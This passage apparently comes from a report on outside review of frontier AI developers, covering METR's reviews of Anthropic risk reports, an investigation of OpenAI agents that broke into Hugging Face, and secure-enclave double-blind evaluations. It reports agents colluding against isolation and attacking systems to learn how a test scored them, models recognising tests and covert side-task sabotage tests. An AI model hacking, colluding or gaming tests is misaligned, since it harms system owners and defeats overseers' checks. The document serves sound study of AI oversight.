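Anthropic chose what to redact from the public version and asked METR to comment on the redactions without revealing the hidden text. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether anything hidden was material to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the compute increase, but it kept the figure secret.

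Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Readers could therefore see that the process had improved Anthropic's report, but they mostly could not see how.

### The survey of sixteen employees

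METR became more open about this in 2026 by publishing two versions of each review, one of the document it first received and one of Anthropic's revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and took three weeks, from February 11 to March 4. METR saw the five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, as well as another internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

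METR accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could safely publish some of the information in one of them. The redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and it learned more from private correspondence. Anthropic disclosed, for instance, that it had found methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about uncaught errors elsewhere. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training exercises that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them, which its staff had then checked by hand.

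METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the strength of the evidence. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's behavioural tests as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also found little evidence that put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer working before release would not have.

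Anthropic's evidence on the model's limits came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the 16 thought so. But at first, three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and METR wrote in its March review that all five then changed their answers to no.

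That turned out to be wrong. Anthropic next asked METR to review the section on automated research in its wider February 2026 risk report, and shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one. The same reviewers had repeated the error when they had only the published account, and caught it when they saw the underlying records.

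The wording of the survey mattered more than the miscount. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. The survey's text also described it as a main input into ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

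METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use supported the same conclusion, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. An adequacy statement of the kind the Oxford proposal describes would need to report these two judgements separately, since a reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the more useful finding that the evidence was inadequate.

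This review ran from March 6 to April 27, and METR published it on May 8. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's text and veto publication. It never used the veto, but it did have METR reword its description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. It was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would at least have noticed if a review never appeared.

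### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic did not have to commission any of these reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has required outside review in some circumstances since version 3. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, the requirement applies only when a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. This is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, roughly a doubling of its pace, probably because of automated research.
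- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's own officers and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets the conditions. The first condition is a weak point because it depends on the kind of judgement that METR had just found poorly supported. If a survey like the one about Opus 4.6 wrongly placed a model below the threshold, the error would also remove the requirement for an outside check.

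In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

Once a review is due, reviewers get better terms than METR had. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. Reviewers must be willing to publish their findings. The policy mentions no veto and leaves them free to publish concerns, including about Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or size.

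Anthropic asks for the commentary within 30 days, which is less time than two of METR's three reviews took. The policy also allows the company to make a decision about a model before the outside reviewers finish. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the risk reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

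### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

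The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August, after their drafts raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

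The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

The team also tested whether it had received all the evidence. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, though it could see only a little over 90% because many transcripts had gaps. A confidential panel could use the same method if it can sample an independent record of the same events, such as server logs. Missing files will show up as entries in that record with no match in the developer's transcripts.

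Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. About 5% of the agents under investigation were running the same model. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were summarising. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

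OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also kept its internal investigation and planned remedies out of scope. One researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the team could not pursue this. The report therefore covers what happened much better than why it happened. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for deeper access in such cases, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents.

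OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers cannot see the redactions, but the investigators state at the top of the public report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

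The investigators also edited their text for emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the report alongside OpenAI's own account, which came out the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that account and did not vouch for it.

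On the AAL scale, this investigation had deeper access to raw evidence than METR's reviews of Anthropic but covered less of the company. None of the four clearly reaches AAL-2.

In September 2026, less than a month ago, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that the terms on access, scope and publication will matter. An evaluator who is always present could notice that 285 transcripts are too few without waiting for another invitation. But if the company still chooses which questions are in scope and can cut the published text, having an evaluator there permanently would mostly help the company learn about itself.

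### Testing before release

Unlike METR's reviewers, most outside testers run their own tests on a model before its release and may see little of the developer's evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

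An older account indicates what a week can buy. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute described three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
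| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Less than a week was therefore enough to run the automated tests but not to check and report the results properly. The institute said that automated tests had low accuracy and gave little confidence that they had found the most advanced capabilities. It also considered the science too young for testers to certify a model as safe. It wrote this account soon after it began joint testing with its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and before it changed its own name in February 2025. Its methods have probably become faster since then.

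Charnock and colleagues sort pre-release access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, based on what testers can reach. These differ from the AALs, which rate how much confidence the findings deserve. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. In their view, these levels correspond respectively to what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. They also argue that longer testing windows reduce errors in both directions, because testers have time to debug tests that make a model look weaker or more dangerous than it is.

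### What a developer may cut

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published its rules on redaction. It shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can mark confidential business information for removal but cannot remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context.

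These rules give the developer less power than the veto in METR's 2026 agreements, but they depend on a clear distinction between a trade secret and a bad result. The issue METR reworded in its March review was both. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good behaviour, and METR replied that the changes in scale and training were too large to support this. METR could not explain how large without revealing a trade secret. It said the missing detail was not essential to any major conclusion, and readers have to take its word for this. A rule like SecureBio's would protect the finding that the argument is weak, though perhaps not the evidence for it.

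Under its rules, SecureBio also keeps a holdout set that it shares with nobody and regularly tests models on it, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. It reports only overall scores so that developers cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

### Testing against a classified yardstick

A US government plan would keep its test of AI models almost completely hidden from the public. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, companies could give government testers access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The testers would measure the model against a classified benchmark. The order requires protection for the companies' intellectual property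 and states that it creates no licensing system.

The White House said the framework was complete but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than their customers did. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Classifying a cyber benchmark makes sense, since its details would show attackers what to practise. But FrontierMath's problems were secret too, and the public still knew what kind of problems they were, how many there were and what percentage each model solved. Under the White House plan, customers would not know which tests a model took, what counted as passing or how the model compared with its rivals. Outsiders could not judge whether the tests were valid or whether the government had applied the same standard to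 each company.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The government could answer those questions without revealing any test items. It could also publish which version of each model it tested, how many days it had to test it, and whether the model had crossed a threshold that independent experts with security clearance had examined.

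### The arrangements compared

| Review | What the outsiders got | Time | Who could limit publication | What they took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, checklist answers, one interview | Ten weeks | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing | Compute estimates; most checklist answers |
| METR on Opus 4.6 sabotage risk (2026) | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Three weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto; METR reworded one issue | Anthropic's private answers |
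| METR on automated research (2026) | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal critique | Seven weeks, plus 11 days to publication | Anthropic could redact or veto; it did neither | Summaries of the follow-up conversations |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (2026) | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Six days on site over less than three weeks | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms | That the transcripts were unredacted; the AI model that read most of them |
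| SecureBio's standing rules | Pre-release models; it also asks for versions without safeguards | Varies; SecureBio discloses it | Developer can mark business secrets but cannot remove bad results | That the tested version resembles the released one |
| White House cyber plan (2026) | Pre-release models, for government testers only | Up to 30 days | The government, which keeps the benchmark classified | For the public, the test and the standard for passing it |

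## How a secure enclave runs a secret test on a secret model

Chip makers designed secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they would rather not trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the company can read whatever its machines hold in memory, and it can run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave guards against both risks. An evaluator with secret prompts and a developer with secret weights also have to guard against each other, which takes further steps beyond the hardware.

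### Memory encryption and the chip's signing key

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system), so most ordinary software runs in them unchanged.

When an enclave starts, the chip generates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

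The chip signs with a separate, permanent private key, which it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, whoever has them can sign false statements about any software.

Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. The enclave on the main processor opens an encrypted channel to the GPU and requests a signed statement of the GPU's firmware and settings. In the later Blackwell generation, the protection covers the main processor, its link to the GPU, the GPU's memory and the connections between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

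### Measuring the software

Encrypted memory does not help if the program inside it is hostile. A customer therefore needs to know which software the enclave is running, and the enclave provides this by *measurement*, which means hashing each layer of software before it runs. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system and then starts it, the operating system hashes the next layer, and so on up to the application. Call the layers L₁ to Lₙ, the hash function H, and joining two strings end to end ‖. The standard form of the chain is:

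> m₀ = a fixed starting value
>
> mᵢ = H( mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ) ), for i = 1 to n

The final value, mₙ, depends on every layer and their order. A tampered operating system cannot remove its own hash from the chain, because the firmware hashed it before it ran and later software can only add to the chain. Real chips split the chain across several registers, but the principle is the same.

On request, the chip signs an *attestation report*, which contains the measurements and two other items:

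> R = ( mₙ, nonce, pk )
>
> signature = Sign( chip's private key, R )

The nonce is a random number the customer has just chosen. The other item, pk, is the public half of a key pair the enclave generated when it started. Only the enclave holds the private half, so only it can read data the customer encrypts with pk.

These measurements describe the software only at the moment it loaded. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the program. An enclave therefore needs an operating system with logins, keyboard and screen disabled, and applications that can send messages out only as intended.

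Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain very capable models, because a model that altered its own weights or test software would change the hash and the enclave would halt. A load-time measurement alone does not detect such changes. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that it covers only the initial state, so a separate Linux component has to hash files as the system opens them. Someone must then compare those hashes with a list and decide what happens if they differ.

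### From a hash to readable code

A customer who has only the measurement mₙ can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not what the software does. *Reproducible builds* connect the measurement to the source code. If the developers publish the source code and set up the build so that it always produces exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild the software, compute the hashes and compare them with the report. A customer can delegate the rebuild to an auditor they trust. One honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

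This does not work for the lowest layers. Intel and AMD keep their processors' internal code closed, so customers have to trust the two companies, as they already do for the signing keys. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the closed code is identical for every customer and the operator cannot alter it to attack one of them. The report also includes the code's version number, so a customer can refuse versions with known flaws. The closed code, the open layers above it and the hardware make up the *trusted computing base*, everything that has to work correctly for the guarantees to hold.

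### Checking before sending

The customer verifies the report before sending any data, since finding a problem afterwards would not bring the data back. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for the nonce, and compares every measurement with the expected value. The customer then encrypts the data with pk and sends it. Each element of the scheme blocks a different trick by a dishonest operator:

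| What the operator tries | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Copying the enclave's memory | The temporary memory key |
| Imitating an enclave on an ordinary computer | The manufacturer's certificate for the chip's signing key |
| Loading an altered operating system | A measurement that differs from the expected one |
| Replaying an old report from an honest enclave | The customer's fresh nonce |
| Passing on a genuine report but diverting the data elsewhere | The enclave's public key, which is inside the signed report |

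Trask and colleagues conclude that an operator would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat the scheme. That holds only if nobody can extract the signing key, and researchers have already extracted such keys from current chips.

### Two users who do not trust each other

In this scheme the customer chose the software and can read it. In an AI evaluation, the developer supplies the code that runs the model, and the evaluator supplies the code that runs the test. The evaluator can confirm the hash of the developer's program, but that program might still copy the prompts to the developer. The developer has the same problem with the evaluator's code, which might copy out the weights.

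In the millionaires' problem, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. To solve it, one of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both people read the program, check the report and send in their numbers. Either person can start the enclave, because neither can change the program without the other seeing a different measurement.

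The solution depends on the developer and the evaluator both reading all the code and keeping only the numbers secret. But the developer's code for running the model may reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores dangerous answers. If each side refuses to show its code, neither can safely approve the other's.

### Hidden code with a limited vocabulary

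Trask and colleagues resolve this by letting each party redact the sensitive parts of its code and restricting what those parts can do. Any program consists of calls to smaller functions, and at a low enough level these functions, such as matrix multiplication, are not secret. Developers want to hide the sequence and arrangement of the calls. The two parties therefore agree on an *allow-list* of public functions that cannot send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere from which it could leave. The redacted code may call only those functions. A tool called syft-restrict checks this inside the enclave and certifies to the other party that the code complies.

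A developer could publish the code that loads the weights, feeds in the prompts and returns the answers, and redact the code that defines the model's layers. The redacted code can use only operations on an allow-list, which includes adding and multiplying tensors (the grids of numbers that models compute with) and excludes anything that opens a network connection. The evaluator can't read the redacted code, but knows that it can't transmit a prompt. The evaluator can redact its scoring method in the same way.

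The allow-list protects secrets, but it does not guarantee an honest test. Redacted arithmetic could still make a refusal more likely whenever a prompt resembles a safety test, while using only calls on the list. The allow-list also does not limit what the results reveal, and these leave the enclave with both parties' consent.

The approach is also hard to apply to commercial models. The developer has to write its inference code (which produces the model's answers) using only public functions, but companies often use proprietary ones for speed. In a 2026 pilot with a Gemini model, Google judged that rewriting its code this way was too much work, so nobody could inspect or allow-list all of it, though the evaluator accepted the enclave anyway.

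### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

Trask and colleagues combine these elements in a procedure called double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts. It uses PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running approved code on data that the code's author cannot see. Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary commercial model in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The procedure has seven steps:

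1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code. They agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts a GPU enclave, usually on a cloud service, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other advantage.
3. Each party separately requests the signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code need to fit together closely, each party uploads a *mock* version of its asset, which the other uses to develop and debug its own code. This step is optional.
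5. Each party uploads its real asset and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reads the other's code, checks the certificate for the redactions and approves the computation.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

A mock asset has the same format as the real one but invented contents. For a set of weapons prompts, it might be a file with the same columns and harmless questions. Without mock assets, the evaluator would have to write code for a model it could not call, and would discover small format mismatches only during the real test. Parties can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.

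The parties upload their secrets at step 5, before they approve each other's code at step 6. This is safe if PySyft never runs code that lacks both approvals. The parties check the version of PySyft in the enclave at step 3, but a serious bug in that version could still expose both secrets, even if the chip worked perfectly.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial with stand-in assets. In that trial, a researcher also attached written policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions to the test code, and both organisations could review a log of every action in the project. The policy on outputs probably deserves the most attention. An evaluator who receives only an average score cannot check the grading of individual answers, while one who receives every answer learns much more about the model.

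### Attestable Audits

Double-blind evaluation delivers a result to the people who took part. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for people who did not take part, such as a customer who wants to know whether the model answering their question is the one that passed the test. It has three steps, each in its own enclave:

1. *Prepare* (optional). The developer loads the full model, and the enclave compresses it to fit the available memory. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
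2. *Audit*. The auditor loads the test code and data, which it has already agreed with a regulator, and the developer loads the model. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. *Use*. A third enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

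The enclaves publish the audit statements in a *transparency log*, a public register. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good audit result could take the signed record to a regulator.

This design isolates both parties' code in a sandbox within the enclave and releases only one overall result, rather than limiting which functions the hidden code may call. This is simpler and suits a fixed benchmark with an automatic score, but it would not suit a test in which human experts read the answers.

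The published pseudocode leaves the result out of the data the enclave signs in the second step, although the text says the signature covers it. A working system would have to sign the result, or anyone relaying it could change the score.

The signed statement from the preparation step shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues say the statement lets a developer convince others that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation, but their own measurements give some reason for caution. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read at once. The rates of toxic answers were almost the same, at 12 and 13 out of 500 prompts (2.4% and 2.6%). A score near a safety threshold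 would need a separate check that compression had not changed the relevant behaviour.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, which had no GPU. They ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, then repeated the runs without an enclave.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
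|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same rental price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower on the same number of cores. Running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it without one, mainly because the prototype required renting a larger machine and leaving half its cores to the host. The enclave cost $5.80 against $0.12 for a GPU, or about 48 times as much, and was about 110 times slower. The paper's introduction gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor *without* an enclave.

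If each answer in the invented Frontier-7B test of 2,400 prompts ran to 300 tokens, the prototype would take about four and a half days and cost $42, while the GPU would take about an hour and cost less than a dollar. The cost is trivial for a safety test, but the delay would matter to a tester with less than a week of access. A leading model would not fit in the machine.

### Successors in 2026

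Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Later work suggests it can be much lower. The Blackwell study reports that, after changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable slowdown on the older H100, though with protection the larger of its two models reached capacity with fewer simultaneous requests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run a whole large model inside enclaves because of memory limits and overhead. Model size probably explains part of the disagreement, since a model that fits on one GPU is much easier to protect than one spread over many. Trask and colleagues, whose test used a single H100, name large clusters as their next milestone.

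Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a more general system on Intel TDX and an H100. It signs statements about training, compression, evaluation and individual answers. For an evaluation, the signed data contain:

> H(model), H(tokenizer), H(test set), H(score), the GPU's own attestation

They also include the name of the operation and a challenge from whoever requested it, which serves as the nonce. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, is easy to overlook, but the same weights can give different answers with a different tokenizer.

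Some data sets are too large to hold in protected memory, so the enclave has to read them from a disk that the operator controls. The operator could swap a record after the enclave had hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the enclave reads it. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different value each time the software read the records in a new random order, so they use a hash that ignores order:

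> MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(number of times b occurs in M)

M is the collection of records, b is one record joined to its position number, and h maps b to a number in a finite field. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Including the position number exposes an operator who delivers record 12 when the software requested record 7.

The reported overhead is below 11% for common operations, measured against a machine with Intel's protection already switched on, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the protection itself. Hashing can add far more time when data is read from disk. Computing statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes with hashing and 332 without it, but hashing added only a few seconds when the data was in protected memory. A safety test of a few thousand prompts easily fits in memory, so the slowdown mainly affects claims about training data.

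Imamura offers another way to handle code that its owner will not show. A public checking program inspects the secret code inside an enclave, and the enclave signs a statement linking the code's hash to the findings. A second enclave compiles the same code and signs a statement linking its hash to that of the finished program. Anyone can then check that both statements contain the same code hash and that the program hash in the second matches the measurement of the program now running. If so, the running program came from the code that the checker inspected. The method also works on weights, where the finding could be a benchmark score, but the prototype only scans short Python scripts for security flaws and has not tested a model.

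A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle serve the same purpose without requiring trust in a chip maker. But larger computations take more work to prove, and Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

### Which kind of verification this provides

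Enclaves provide verification in one of its four senses, *execution*, which means confirming that the agreed computation ran on the agreed inputs and gave the reported result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the claims that a regulator might one day use hardware to check, but says the technology needs more research before it is ready for that use on AI chips.

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer uploads the weights after the chip has measured the software. Unless the approved code also hashes the weights and includes the hash in a signed report, the evaluator knows only that the developer supplied *some* model. The other two systems for testing models include that hash. It becomes useful when someone can compare it with the hash of the model customers use, which requires the third step of Attestable Audits. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither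 Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two of the main services through which companies use AI models, offers answers from an enclave through its public interface. A developer could therefore submit an especially cautious version for testing and sell another.

The guarantee covers only what happens inside the enclave. If the evaluator takes the answers out and grades them by hand, the signed record covers the answers but not the grades.

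The hashes make a rerun easier because both parties can use them to confirm that the files are the same. Both must still upload their secrets again, and the scores may differ a little. The three runs of the compressed Llama on ordinary processors scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling of the model's words.

Enclaves do not establish *validity*. A chip would have signed FrontierMath's original, depressed scores as readily as correct ones.

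A signed statement does not justify inferring a safety claim from a score. A developer can also report only its most favourable run, because the statement shows only that one audit produced one result. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on these statements specify the audit and its settings in advance. The risk of selective reporting is greatest when the test is public and the developer can run it alone. When the evaluator holds the prompts, the developer cannot run the test without the evaluator, so at least one outsider knows how many attempts there were.

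## What the enclave pilots showed and what still had to be trusted

OpenMined and its partners have tried double-blind evaluation twice, first in 2024 with harmless stand-ins for the secret assets and then in 2026 with a commercial model and unpublished prompts. The 2024 trial measured how long two organisations need to agree on a computation. The 2026 pilot showed that a company and an outside evaluator would entrust real assets to an enclave, though the terms required more trust from the evaluator than from the company.

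### The 2024 trial

Trask and colleagues ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of a confidential test. Each side kept its asset on its own small computer cluster. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine that combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100.

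With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent almost all of the rest writing and approving the computation. Because the enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, an evaluator who revised a test ten times at that pace would spend about four and a half hours writing and approving code. Practice would shorten this, but a proprietary model would probably lengthen it, since GPT-2's design is public and nobody had to negotiate over hidden code.

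The figure also leaves out preparation, since both organisations had to set up their clusters and change their firewall rules before the call. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, describes interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, non-profits, policy advisers and academics. Even when the enclave protections worked as intended, collaborations struggled with the approval process, with unclear rules about who enforced which policy, and with security guarantees that non-specialists could not interpret. Participants in the 2024 trial also found the guarantees hard to interpret, and wanted something like the lock icon that web browsers show for an encrypted connection.

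### The 2026 pilot

The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, which were meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

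AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyber-attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompt writers had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely, even within the working groups that set the benchmark's criteria.

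The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with Intel's TDX and a single H100. Google loaded the weights uncompressed so that the results would apply to the model itself. Testing a compressed copy had been a weakness of the Attestable Audits prototype. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them.

Google and OpenMined call this a world first, which is accurate if read narrowly. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, had already run encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google Cloud product. The pilot was new in running a large company's proprietary language model on another organisation's secret test.

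### What the partners published

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's findings, but the report contains no scores. Trask and colleagues also do not say how many prompts AVERI or Singapore ran, how many people graded the answers, how often the graders agreed or how long the runs took. They describe the benchmark as AILuminate 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so readers could not tell which version was used even if a score appeared later.

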